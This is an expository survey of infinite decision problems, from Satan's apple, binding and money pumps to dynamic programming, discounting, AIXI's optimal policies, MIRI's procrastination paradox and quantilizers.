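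Suppose Eve must decide all at once which pieces to take. Arntzenius and colleagues accept Satan's premise but say his conclusion doesn't follow. They return to the party outfit to explain why the argument is tempting. If a pair of green trousers goes better than any other pair with every combination of your other clothes, you should wear the green trousers. A finite wardrobe has a best outfit, and that outfit must include them, because swapping them into any outfit without them would improve it.

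This proof works only if there is a best outfit, and Eve has no best selection of pieces. Any finite selection is worse than the same selection with one more piece, and every infinite selection is worse than taking nothing. She can improve any selection that leaves out piece 1 by adding it, but this doesn't show that there is an ideal selection that includes it. They conclude that in infinite cases "rationality does not require one to choose one's dominant options". Eve can rationally leave out a piece even though taking it would be better whatever else she took.

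This is their first thesis. It means Eve doesn't have to take the whole apple, but it leaves open how much she should take, and their advice to pick a large number is as vague here as it was for lifespans.

### Deciding one piece at a time

Now suppose that Satan offers the pieces one after another. In Meacham's version, he offers the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so that after two minutes he has offered them all. Arntzenius and colleagues say that what Eve should do depends on how her present choice affects her later ones.

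If she is confident that taking piece 1 would lead her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse all the rest, she should refuse it, because she prefers no apple in the Garden to a whole apple outside it.

If she is certain that her present choice does not affect her later ones, she should treat those later choices as fixed and, by Satan's argument, take the piece in front of her. If she is always certain of this, she should take every piece. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is then rationally required to get herself expelled.

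They argue that planning to take a million pieces and then stop would not help her avoid this if she is free to revise the plan. After a million pieces, she can still take one more, and her reason for doing so is as strong as it was for the first piece.

They make their conclusion easier to accept by replacing Eve with an infinite row of advisers. Each adviser sits in a separate cubicle, cares only about Eve, and decides whether she takes one particular piece. Adviser 37 knows nothing he does will affect the others, and we can even suppose the others have already decided. Whatever they decided, Eve does better if he lets her have piece 37. Every other adviser is in the same position, so all of them rationally say yes, and Eve loses her place in the Garden.

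If the advisers think alike, adviser 37's refusal is evidence that the others will refuse too. This would matter to an evidential decision theorist, who judges an act by what one should expect on learning that one has done it. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists, who judge an act by what it brings about, and refusing piece 37 doesn't cause anyone else to refuse.

The analogy with advisers also bears on whether Eve's series of choices could be irrational even though each choice is rational. Arntzenius and colleagues deny that sequences of choices have norms of their own. They argue that a decision is always made at a particular time, so a norm for a whole sequence could not move anyone to act. On their view, Eve can't be criticized if none of her individual choices can be.

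Arntzenius and colleagues test this denial on the case of Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and will win a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, and he happens to say "0" every time. Someone who accepts norms for sequences can call the whole series irrational. Arntzenius and colleagues say that if Fred could have formed an intention at the start to keep saying "1", which would have made the prize more likely, his failure to form it was irrational. If he couldn't, he made no irrational decision.

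### What binding achieves

Their second thesis is that agents who can't bind themselves may suffer for it without being irrational. An agent binds itself by fixing its later choices in advance so that it cannot reconsider them. Ulysses did this when he had his crew tie him to the mast, because he expected the Sirens' song to distort what he wanted. Eve needs to bind herself even though her wants never change.

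If Eve can bind herself before the first offer, she can commit to taking only the first million pieces, but committing to the first million and one would be better. The plans are ordered just like the selections she could have made all at once, and no plan is best. Binding turns the series of choices back into a single choice like the number-naming game. It keeps her in the Garden but does not settle how many pieces she should take.

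The binding also has to be very reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with observing that tiny independent chances of a lapse are enough to ruin Eve. Suppose that after resolving to stop, she has a one in ten million chance of taking each later piece. She will probably refuse the next thousand, but over infinitely many offers she is certain to take infinitely many pieces. If the chance of a lapse instead halved with every offer, the expected number of lapses would be finite, so she would be certain to take only finitely many.

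### Meacham's objection

Meacham turns this defence into a general principle. According to the Binding Principle, if a theory of choice gives a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne confirmed to Meacham that the principle represents their view, though they didn't state it in these words.

Binding here has to mean having extra options, each of which leads directly to the outcome that some plan would have produced. A strong will isn't enough, because a strong-willed agent who planned to follow standard decision theory at every step would still take every piece, and one who kept to a plan that violated the theory would no longer be following it.

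Meacham argues that the principle would upset other debates in decision theory, including the one over Newcomb's problem. In that problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with a second box that contains a thousand dollars. A predictor who is almost always right has put a million dollars in the closed box if she expected you to take it alone, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because their choice can't change what the closed box contains, and usually leave with a thousand dollars. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box and usually leave with a million. They argue that the causal theorists' smaller winnings count against causal decision theory.

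Causal theorists have answered with cases in which evidential theorists also do badly. In one, both boxes are transparent. Followers of either theory will take both boxes once they can see the contents. The predictor foresees this, so they get only a thousand dollars.

In another case, the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten baseball games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. An evidential theorist always bets on the Red Sox, because a win pays more and a loss costs less, and can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A causal theorist ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and can expect to win $7.

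The Binding Principle excuses evidential theorists in both cases. If they could bind themselves, they would commit to taking one box before they saw the contents, and to betting on the Yankees before they heard the prediction. But binding doesn't always help causal theorists. If the predictor filled Newcomb's boxes before a causal theorist was born, nothing the theorist does can affect the prediction. So causal theorists who use the principle to explain Eve's expulsion lose two of their replies to the charge that their theory makes people poor.

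The principle also has consequences that causal theorists would welcome. Suppose Death has predicted which of two cities a man will visit tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. As the man walks towards either city, he becomes more confident that Death is in it and turns back, so he wanders the desert for hours. If he could bind himself, he would walk straight to one of the cities, so the principle does not count his wandering against causal decision theory.

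Beyond these consequences, Meacham's main objection to the principle is that it replaces Eve's problem with a different one. If Eve could bind herself, she would have more options, and so she would face a different problem. Saying that the theory would treat her well if she could bind herself therefore only describes how it would treat her in some other situation.

Defenders of the principle might appeal to the idea that "ought" implies "can". If an agent who cannot bind herself to a plan would come to ruin under every rule of choice, it would be unfair to blame any one rule. Meacham accepts this but denies that every rule leads such an agent to ruin.

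### Keeping to a plan

His example is a rule he calls cohesive decision theory. At each step, Eve follows the overall plan that was best by the beliefs and utilities she had at the start. She does what she would have bound herself to do if she could.

But no plan is best in Satan's apple. Meacham allows for such cases by permitting any ε-optimal option or, if there is no supremum, any option above some very high level. He says he adopts this form of satisficing for convenience, and that we could instead use a theory that only ranks the options.

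With this allowance, cohesive decision theory permits Eve to stop but, as Meacham notes, doesn't require her to. Suppose any plan to take at least a million pieces, but not infinitely many, is good enough. When Satan offers her piece 2,000,000, accepting fits a plan to take three million. When he offers her piece 3,000,000, accepting fits a plan to take four million. Each of Eve's choices can fit some good enough plan, and yet she can take the whole apple. To be sure of staying in the Garden, she must follow one good enough plan throughout.

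Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice requires this kind of constancy. A resolute agent adopts a plan and later carries it out because they adopted it, even if departing from it would look better on fresh consideration. David Gauthier and Michael Bratman have defended related views. Meacham says rules like theirs forbid Eve to go on taking pieces if she has already planned to stop.

Resoluteness is easiest to defend when the original plan was the best one available. If Ulysses could have stayed on course by willpower alone, giving in to the Sirens would have made things worse by his original standards. But if Eve takes one more piece than she planned and then stops, she does better by her original standards. To be resolute, she has to refuse a piece she would have added to her plan if she had thought of it earlier.

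She can still say that if she accepted every such improvement, she would end up outside the Garden. This is a good reason to stop somewhere, but not to stop at a million rather than a million and one. She could allow herself a single revision, but two would have been better than one, and three better than two, so there is no best number of revisions either.

### Predicting one's own choices

Bartha and colleagues explore whether Eve can stop without binding or resolve by thinking carefully about what she is likely to do next. Suppose she takes the pieces in order and gets no more after her first refusal. Taking a piece now gives her the chance to take the rest, so whether taking it is better depends on what she does afterward.

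For example, suppose Eve starts with a 1 per cent credence that she will take every piece, and thinks that if she doesn't, her chance of taking at least n pieces is 2⁻ⁿ. On Meacham's utilities, taking piece 1 has an expected utility of about 0.48, while refusing it gives her 0, so she takes it. She now has more reason to think she will never stop. If she took piece 2 as well, her credence that she would take every piece would be almost 4 per cent, and her expected utility would be about 0.45. Refusing piece 2 gives her 0.5 for certain, so she refuses.

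But Eve could have predicted this. If she knows she will refuse piece 2, she should not have thought she might take the whole apple. And if she is certain to stop at some point, piece 2 looks worth taking after all.

Bartha and colleagues therefore use a model of deliberation from Brian Skyrms. Eve starts with a probability of taking each piece if she reaches it. She works out which choice has the higher expected utility, raises the probability of that choice a little, and recalculates with the new probabilities. She has finished deliberating when the probabilities stop changing.

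They prove that this can happen only if every probability is 0 or 1. If Eve's chances of refusing the later pieces add up to infinity, she is certain to stop eventually, so every piece is worth taking and any probability between 0 and 1 will rise. If the chances add up to a finite amount, the probability that she will take all the remaining pieces approaches 1 as she goes on. From some piece onwards, refusing is better, so any probability below 1 will fall. Once every later piece has a probability of exactly 1, a similar argument rules out an intermediate probability for any earlier piece.

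Every assignment of 0s and 1s is an equilibrium in this model, because the rule for adjusting probabilities never changes a 0 or a 1. In one equilibrium Eve takes exactly seven pieces, in another exactly a million, and in another all of them. The model therefore doesn't determine how many she should take or guarantee that she will stay in the Garden.

The equilibria also seem fragile, because none survives every small change to Eve's probabilities of taking the pieces. Suppose she would refuse infinitely many pieces on reaching them, and we raise her probability of taking one of these slightly above 0. Taking it looks better, since she will still stop later, so the probability keeps rising. Now suppose she would refuse only finitely many, and we lower her probability of taking a piece beyond the last refusal slightly below 1. That probability keeps falling, because taking the piece would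 lead to expulsion.

### Money pumps and tragic sequences

Eve's preferences are transitive and free of cycles, but a dealer can exploit her much as one exploited the stamp collector. Suppose he sells her the pieces one at a time, each for a quarter of what it is worth to her. She pays 1/8 of a unit for piece 1, 1/16 for piece 2 and so on, for a total of a quarter of a unit. But she now owns infinitely many pieces and faces expulsion, so she would pay up to 9 units more to return them all. She would then have no pieces, as at the start, but would have lost everything she paid the dealer.

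Bartha and colleagues compare Eve's situation to having intransitive preferences. Taking no pieces is better than taking all of them, taking one is better than taking none, taking two is better than taking one, and so on. This series of improvements approaches taking all of them, the option it started from. They conclude that if neither binding nor deliberation solves the problem, money-pump arguments are invalid, because Eve is open to a money pump even though nothing seems wrong with her preferences.

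A defender of money pumps can restrict the argument to finite series of trades. The stamp collector loses thirty cents in three trades, whereas Eve is ahead after any finite number of purchases. The restriction has some independent support, since infinite series often lack properties that finite ones have, as in McGee's bets.

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, rejects even the finite version. He calls a sequence of actions tragic if, at every time, the agent would rather have performed some other available sequence. Satan's apple is one of his examples, but another, adapted from Derek Parfit, has only two steps. A young Russian nobleman with left-wing views will inherit $100,000 at the age of 60, and he knows he will be right-wing by then. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing ones.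 At both ages he would rather make neither donation than both, because the two would cancel out. But at each age he prefers to make the donation he can make then, whatever he does at the other.

Hedden compares the nobleman to two prisoners. Each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. We don't usually call the pair irrational, and Hedden thinks we should treat the younger and older nobleman, or Eve at different moments, the same way.

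Hedden's argument rests on a view about what an agent's options are. On this view, an option must be something you can do and believe you can do, and two people with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. Suppose you and an exact mental duplicate stand beside a fast river, and only you are strong enough to cross. Neither of you can tell whether you are strong enough, so it would be odd to say that you ought to cross and your duplicate ought not to. But you can both decide to try. He concludes that your options are the decisions you can make now. A sequence of actions spread over time isn't one of them, so it can't be something you ought or ought not to do.

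If this is right, a money pump doesn't by itself show that the agent's preferences are irrational. The stamp collector's preferences may still be irrational for another reason, which Hedden sketches. To prefer one thing to another with good reason, you must have more reason to want the first. But "more" is transitive, so your reasons can't support every preference in a cycle. Reasons can support all of Eve's preferences, which Hedden thinks are probably rational.

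Eve is one person, unlike a row of advisers or a pair of prisoners, and she will be expelled because of what she did. This is a natural objection to comparing her with them, but it doesn't show what she should have decided differently at any particular time.

Hedden's account also allows for plans, because a person can decide now on a whole sequence of actions. If Eve believes she would carry out a decision to take exactly a million pieces, she can make that decision before the first offer, and it is much better than deciding about piece 1 alone. If she doubts she would carry it out, the decision may be worth no more to her than deciding to take piece 1. The dispute over norms for sequences therefore matters most for agents who can't trust themselves to follow a plan.

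Hedden recognises that in Satan's apple, even an agent who could settle everything at once would have no best decision. He says any threshold number of pieces would be arbitrary, and suggests we may have to rank the choices instead.

### Whether every plan is equally open to criticism

Bales's more recent *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders* uses this lack of a best sequence to defend causal decision theory. It replies to two arguments that the theory leads its followers into losses they could have foreseen and avoided, one of which uses Satan's apple. Such arguments assume that it is irrational to carry out a sequence of choices knowing that you would prefer another available sequence. But in Satan's apple, Eve would prefer another available sequence whatever she does. If she stops after a million pieces, for example, she would have preferred a million and one. Every sequence is therefore irrational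 on this assumption, so it gives us no reason to fault causal decision theory in particular for telling her to take every piece.

The other argument comes from Martin Peterson. Jacob can accept an endless series of bets, but if he ever refuses one, he gets no more offers. If he bets forever, he is certain to lose his stake. Bales replies that Jacob's choice depends on what he believes he will do later. If he is certain that he will take every later bet, then under causal decision theory he should refuse the present one. If he isn't certain, he may bet, but then he doesn't foresee the loss. Either way, he doesn't knowingly accept a certain loss by following the theory.

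Someone might answer the first reply by saying that a sequence is irrational only if it leaves the agent worse off than at the start. On this view, taking the whole apple would be irrational, but taking a million pieces would not. Bales thinks this view gives too much importance to where the agent starts. If it is irrational to knowingly make yourself worse off than you were, it should be just as irrational to knowingly make yourself worse off than you could have been.

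But a critic of causal decision theory can compare plans without giving a special role to the starting point. On Meacham's utilities, if Eve takes the first ten pieces, she falls short of the supremum by less than a thousandth of a unit, while if she takes them all, she falls short by 10 units. Even where utility has no supremum, as in "Trumped", accepting every deal is worse than accepting any finite number of them. So a theory that requires Eve to take every piece commits her to a plan that is not just imperfect but worse than every plan that would have kept her in the Garden.

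## How reward-maximising agents behave when no policy is best

Eve's choices about the apple are one example of a problem in which an agent acts step by step and collects rewards along the way. Dynamic programming is the mathematical theory of such problems. Designers of artificial agents use it to work out what a reward-maximising agent would do. It also includes exact results about when a best plan exists and how much an agent can achieve when there is none.

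### Rewards, policies and values

Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* describes a system with finitely many states. Each day an agent observes the current state and chooses one of finitely many actions. The state and action determine an immediate income, now usually called a reward, and the probability of each next state. Such a system is a Markov decision process. Other writers also allow infinitely many states.

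A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. It can depend on everything that has happened so far, and it can assign probabilities to actions. A stationary policy always takes the same action in the same state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total reward from that state onwards. The optimal value of a state is the supremum of its values under all policies, and a policy is optimal if it attains this supremum from every state.

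An agent's discount factor determines how much it values later rewards relative to earlier ones. With a factor of 0.99, each step of delay reduces a reward's value to the agent by 1 per cent, while with a factor of 1, delay makes no difference.

### A stopping problem

Suppose an agent can stop at any step and doesn't discount future rewards. It gets a reward of 1 − 2⁻ⁿ for stopping at step n, which is 0.5 at step 1, 0.75 at step 2, 0.875 at step 3 and so on. It gets 0 if it never stops. These are the utilities Meacham gives Eve for taking n pieces, except that an agent who never stops gets 0 instead of −9.

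At every step, the agent can still get a reward as close to 1 as it likes by waiting long enough, so the upper limit on its expected reward is always 1. No policy reaches this limit, because stopping always gives a reward below 1. Choosing the stopping time at random doesn't help, since an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1.

The usual way to find an optimal policy is to solve the optimality equation. It states that the highest attainable value of a state is the most the agent can get, over all its actions, from the immediate reward plus the expected highest attainable value of the next state. If V(n) is the highest attainable value at step n, the equation for the stopping problem is

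V(n) = max{1 − 2⁻ⁿ, V(n + 1)}.

Setting V(n) to 1 for every n solves the equation V(n) = max(1 − 2⁻ⁿ, V(n + 1)). An agent might then always take the action that gives the maximum, so that its highest attainable value never falls. At each step n, stopping is worth 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and going on is worth V(n + 1), which is 1, so the agent never stops and ends up with 0.

An agent that only wants to be within 0.01 of the supremum can stop at step 7, where the reward is about 0.992. The reward at step 6 is about 0.984, which is too low. The rule "stop at step 7 or any later step" is a stationary policy, and it comes within 0.01 of the supremum wherever the agent starts.

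### Why waiting is safe for costs but not for rewards

*Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models* (Ross, 1972) gives a similar example by Ralph Strauch, in which stopping at step i earns a reward of 1 − 1/i. Strauch had proved that an agent minimising non-negative costs does as well as possible by always taking an action that the optimality equation selects. The stopping example shows that this isn't true when an agent is maximising rewards.

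The proof shows why costs and rewards differ. Suppose an agent follows the equation for n steps and then switches to a nearly optimal policy. Its total is nearly optimal, because none of its first n actions changed the total it could still expect. If the total consists of costs, the costs from the first n steps can't exceed it. This holds for every n, so an agent that follows the equation forever also has a nearly minimal cost. If the total consists of rewards, the first n steps may have contributed nothing to it. In the stopping problem, an agent that waits for n steps and then acts sensibly gets almost 1, but all of it comes after the switch.

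Ross states a condition under which following the equation does work for rewards. The expected highest attainable value of the agent's current state must approach 0 over time, so that less and less reward is left to collect. The stopping problem fails this condition because that value stays at 1 forever.

When an agent is minimising costs, it can be right to put off a payment forever. In another of Ross's examples, an agent can stay in state 1 for nothing or pay 1 to move to state 2, where everything is free. It should stay in state 1 forever. But the values of the policy "always pay at once" also satisfy the optimality equation, because delaying the payment by one step saves nothing.

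Blackwell proved that this second kind of error can't happen with non-negative rewards. A policy is then optimal exactly when its own values satisfy the equation. In the stopping problem, no policy meets this condition. For example, the values of "never stop" are all 0, and the agent could do better at any step by stopping.

### How close a policy can come

The stopping problem needs infinitely many states because the prize is different at every step. Finite problems usually do have an optimal policy. One exists if states and actions are finite and the process ends after a fixed number of steps, according to *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026). If a finite process continues forever but the agent discounts future rewards, the supremum is the maximum over a finite set of stationary policies, according to *On the Complexity of Robust Markov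 Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026). *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (2025) notes that stationary policies are also enough for finite problems with non-negative rewards and no discounting.

In 1967 Blackwell studied undiscounted problems with non-negative rewards and possibly infinitely many states. Peerzada (2024), in *Positive Dynamic Programming*, restates one of Blackwell's examples. In state n, the agent can cash in for 2ⁿ − 1 dollars or go on. If it goes on, it reaches state n + 1 with probability 1/2; otherwise the process ends and it gets nothing. If the agent in state n plans to go on k times and then cash in, it expects (2ⁿ⁺ᵏ − 1)/2ᵏ dollars, which is 2ⁿ − 2⁻ᵏ. The supremum is 2ⁿ, and no plan reaches it.

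No stationary policy comes within 50 cents of the supremum from every state. If it never cashes in, it earns nothing. If it cashes in at some state n, it earns 2ⁿ − 1 dollars from there, one dollar less than the supremum. An agent that remembers where it started can come within a cent of the supremum from any state by going on seven times and then cashing in.

Two years later, Donald Ornstein proved a more favourable result. Peerzada explains that if the states form a finite or countably infinite set and every highest attainable value is finite, then for any percentage below 100 there is a stationary policy that achieves at least that percentage of the supremum from every state. In Blackwell's example, an agent can continue from any state before 7 and cash in immediately at state 7 or later. It then earns more than 99 per cent of the supremum wherever it starts. From state 20 it still falls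 one dollar short, but the supremum there is over a million dollars.

If the highest attainable values have a common upper bound, a small enough percentage shortfall is also a small absolute shortfall. In that case, for any margin ε there is a stationary ε-optimal policy, as in the stopping problem.

Ornstein's result fails if there are uncountably many states. He built a counterexample with a level of states for every ordinal below the first uncountable one. From each state, the agent can make its chance of reaching a goal as close to 1 as it likes, but for every stationary policy there is some state from which the chance is less than 1/2. Frid (1970), in *On a problem of D. Blackwell from the theory of dynamic programming*, proved a weaker result for this setting. For any probability distribution over starting states and any fraction below 1, some stationary policy achieves at least that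 fraction of the supremum, except perhaps from a set of states with probability 0.

When losses are possible and there are infinitely many actions, an agent can do much worse by always making the same choice in a given state than by varying it, even with only three states. In another of Ornstein's examples, an agent in state a picks a whole number n. With probability 1/n it moves to state c, loses a dollar and stays there. Otherwise it moves to state b, which leads back to a, where it picks again. An agent that always picks the same number is certain to lose the dollar eventually, even if the number is a trillion. If it picks 2,000, then 4,000, then 8,000 and so on, its total chance of losing is at most one in a thousand. Starting with a higher number would make this chance smaller, but never zero.

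### When the supremum is infinite

Ross also describes a process that amounts to the number-naming game. In state n, the agent can go on to state n + 1 or stop and collect one unit at each of the next n steps. An agent that chooses without using chance collects a finite total. But suppose it stops in state n with probability 1/(n + 1). It is certain to stop eventually, and the probability that it stops in state n is 1/(n(n + 1)). State n therefore adds 1/(n + 1) to the expected total, and the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit.

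This policy reaches the supremum, which is infinite, so it counts as optimal. But the agent always collects a finite amount, and it could have collected more by continuing from the state where it stopped. The same was true of the random devices with infinite means, which a player could improve by adding one to the result.

*Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025) describes a process in which rewards multiply instead of adding up, and the agent may leave at any time with what it has accumulated. An agent that waits is almost certain to pass any threshold it sets, so the supremum of expected reward is again infinite. Some policy with unlimited memory achieves infinite expected reward, but no policy that depends only on the current state does.

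### A finite problem with no best policy

Even a process with three states and two actions can lack an optimal policy if the agent evaluates its rewards in an unusual way. *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that take a weighted average of the expected rewards at all steps. The weights are only finitely additive, so each step can have weight 0, just as each number can have probability 0 in a device that picks a whole number fairly.

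In the example, the agent chooses at every odd step between taking one unit of reward immediately and taking one unit at the next step. Half of the total weight is spread evenly over the odd steps. The other half lies entirely on the even steps, and also entirely on the multiples of 4, of 8, and of every higher power of 2.

Suppose the agent takes the later unit only when the next step is a multiple of 2ⁿ, and otherwise takes the unit immediately. It gets full value from the half of the weight on even steps and loses a fraction 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the value from the other half. Its payoff is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, as in the stopping problem. A larger n is always better, and the supremum is 1.

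To reach 1, the agent would have to take the unit immediately at all but a negligible proportion of steps. But a negligible proportion of steps also has no weight in the second half. An agent that never takes the later unit gets only 1/2. Flesch and colleagues prove that no policy, randomised or not, reaches 1.

By contrast, a theorem published by Abraham Neyman in 2023 shows that every finite process has an optimal stationary policy if the evaluation respects the time value of money. This condition means that one stream of rewards is at least as good as another if the first stream's running total is never behind. The weights in the example violate this condition, because an agent that always takes the unit immediately is never behind in its running total, but other policies get a higher payoff.

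### What discounting repairs

Discounting gives an agent a reason not to wait. With a discount factor of 0.99, stopping at step n in the original stopping problem is worth 0.99ⁿ × (1 − 2⁻ⁿ). This is about 0.921 at step 5, 0.927 at step 6 and 0.925 at step 7, so step 6 is best.

Suppose the prize at step n is n. Waiting from step n to step n + 1 then multiplies the discounted prize by 0.99 × (n + 1)/n. This factor is more than 1 before step 99, exactly 1 at step 99 and less than 1 afterwards. Steps 99 and 100 therefore tie for best, and each is worth about 36.6. If the prize is 2ⁿ instead, waiting one more step always multiplies the discounted prize by 1.98, so there is still no best step.

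| Prize at step n | Best step, factor 0.9 | Best step, factor 0.99 | Best step, factor 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 2⁻ⁿ | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| n | 9 and 10 | 99 and 100 | 999 and 1,000 |
| 2ⁿ | none | none | none |

If the prize for stopping at step n is 2ⁿ, every step is an equally good time to stop when the discount factor is exactly 1/2, and the agent should stop immediately when it is smaller. When the factor is between 1/2 and 1, waiting one more step before stopping is always better, so no policy is best. A discount factor below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee a best policy unless something also limits how fast the rewards grow.

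*Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) gives the standard theorem. If every reward is at most R in size, the discount factor γ is below 1 and each state has finitely many actions, then an optimal stationary policy exists. No value can exceed R/(1 − γ), which is 100 if R is 1 and γ is 0.99. The rewards remaining after n steps are worth at most 100 × 0.99ⁿ when discounted to the start. This limit approaches 0 as n grows, so an agent that follows the optimality equation no longer postpones everything. Rewards don't have to be bounded, though, since the prize n has no bound and still gives a best step.

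With discounting, the best policy can depend heavily on a discount factor that the designer chose for convenience. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) explains that in finite processes the exact factor stops mattering once it is close enough to 1. Blackwell proved in 1962 that some policy is optimal for every factor between some threshold and 1, and this policy also gives the highest long-run average reward. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) adds that the factors from 0 up to 1 divide into finitely many intervals, each with a policy that is optimal throughout it.

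The first two rows of the table have no such policy, because the best step rises without limit as the factor approaches 1. A designer who wants a patient agent can always improve on a given factor by choosing one closer to 1. Chakravarty's objection to arbitrary repairs in savings problems seems to apply here too.

### When AIXI has an optimal policy

AIXI is an idealised agent defined by Marcus Hutter. It gives some probability to every environment in a very large class of computable environments, favouring simpler ones, and maximises its expected discounted reward. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter cite a theorem by Lattimore and Hutter and state three conditions that together guarantee that an optimal policy exists.

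- The discount weights for all future steps have a finite sum.
- Rewards are bounded.
- The sets of possible actions and percepts are finite. A percept is what the agent receives at each step, including its reward.

We can see why these conditions are enough by taking a sequence of policies whose values approach the supremum. Only finitely many histories are possible in the first k steps, so there are only finitely many ways to act in them. Infinitely many policies in the sequence must therefore agree on the first step, infinitely many of those on the first two steps, and so on. These shared choices define a single policy. For every k, its first k steps match those of policies whose values are as close as we like to the supremum.

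Under these conditions, policies that agree for a long time have nearly the same value. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and values are scaled so that the highest possible is 1, then policies that agree for the first 1,000 steps differ in value by less than 0.0001. The new policy's value therefore can't be below the supremum.

The proof fails for the undiscounted stopping problem at this last point. The policies "stop at step 1", "stop at step 2" and so on have values that approach 1, but combining them gives "never stop", which has value 0 even though it agrees with "stop at step 1,000" for the first 999 steps. Discounting is still needed even though AIXI has finitely many possible percepts and so couldn't receive infinitely many different prizes, because an environment could give a reward of 1 with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, and 0 otherwise, for stopping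 at step n.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), by Lattimore and Hutter, also allows discount weights with an infinite sum, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. An agent with these weights that received one unit of reward at every step would have an infinite total. Lattimore and Hutter therefore restrict the possible environments so that values exist, and then prove that an optimal policy exists.

The theorem about AIXI does not rule out ties. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out that when two actions are both optimal, the definition of AIXI doesn't determine which one it takes. No computer could run AIXI exactly, and a policy that is optimal for AIXI's mixture of environments may not do well in the environment AIXI actually faces.

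*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) examines whether a single policy could learn to act optimally in every computable environment. If the discount function is computable, no policy's shortfall from the optimum approaches 0 in all of these environments. Some policies' average shortfall over time does approach 0 if the discount factor is constant, but for some very far-sighted discount functions no policy achieves even this. For AIXI, finite sums of discount weights were enough to guarantee a best policy, so a given mixture of environments can have a best policy even when no policy learns to act optimally in every environment.

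### The procrastination paradox

An agent can also put something off forever because it trusts its later self too much. Eliezer Yudkowsky and other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied this in 2013 while trying to work out how an agent that rewrites its own program could know the new version was safe.

Suppose one agent in an endless series has to press a button, and it doesn't matter when. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. Agent 1 reasons that agent 2 will either press the button or find a proof that a later agent will. Agent 1 trusts agent 2's proofs, so it concludes that somebody will press the button later in either case, and doesn't press it. Every other agent can reason the same way about the next one, so nobody presses the button.

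The conclusion that somebody will press the button is therefore false, although every agent has proved it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a relevant theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every theory in an infinite series includes ordinary arithmetic and proves that everything the next one proves is true, then all these theories have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model contains extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). In such a model, "an agent with some number presses the button" can be true because the agent's number is one of the extra ones.

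So the theories in any such series cannot all be true of the ordinary numbers. Trust of this kind must end after finitely many successors, just as a chain in which each item is worse than the last must end if the ordering is well-founded.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe two opposite ways an agent can go wrong. An agent that trusts its future versions too readily may put off an important task forever, while one that is too strict can't justify even obviously safe changes to itself. They call the second problem the Löbian obstacle, after Löb's theorem. The theorem states that if a theory that includes arithmetic proves that a statement is true if provable in that theory, then the theory also proves the statement itself. A consistent theory therefore can't prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy,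 so an agent that uses it can't give a general proof that a successor using the same theory is trustworthy either. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* covers the wider question of how an agent can reason reliably about future versions more intelligent than itself.

In the button problem, pressing the button at any step is worth the same, say 1, so all the steps tie for best and the first agent could press it. The agents fail because they trust their successors in a way that leads them to a false conclusion. In the stopping problem, by contrast, an agent can predict its later choices perfectly and still have no best step. If we changed the prize for pressing the button at step n from 1 to 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, the agents would still have the problem with trust and would also have no best step.

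In both problems, waiting one more step leaves the highest attainable value unchanged, but waiting forever is worth nothing. So even an agent that doesn't reason about proofs could fail to press the button, if it follows the optimality equation and breaks ties by waiting. Its values would not approach 0, so Ross's condition fails here too.

A deadline prevents the paradox. The last agent has no successor and presses the button, so the agents before it are right to expect this. With a discount factor of 0.99, pressing immediately is worth 1 per cent more than leaving it to the next agent, so the first agent should press however much it trusts its successors. But discounting gives no reason to think that this trust is justified.

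### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, an agent that never needs a best option. It ranks the actions in some base distribution by expected utility, then selects at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. The base distribution might be the actions a person would take, with their usual probabilities.

Suppose an agent in the number-naming game uses a base distribution that gives each number n from 1 upwards the probability 2⁻ⁿ. The numbers from 4 upwards make up the top eighth, because their probabilities add up to 1/8. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 therefore names 4 with probability 1/2, 5 with probability 1/4, 6 with probability 1/8 and so on. Its mean result is 5, compared with 2 for the base distribution. If q falls between the totals for two successive numbers, the quantilizer includes only part of the lower number's probability,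 so its choice is always defined even though no number is best.

Taylor was mainly worried about harm that the agent's utility function leaves out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, reports that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The limit holds because the quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Suppose that naming a number above 20 would do a million units of harm. The base distribution does this with a probability of about one in a million, so its expected harm is about 0.95 units. With q = 1/8, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most eight times as great, or about 7.6 units. An agent that named a very large number would cause the full million units.

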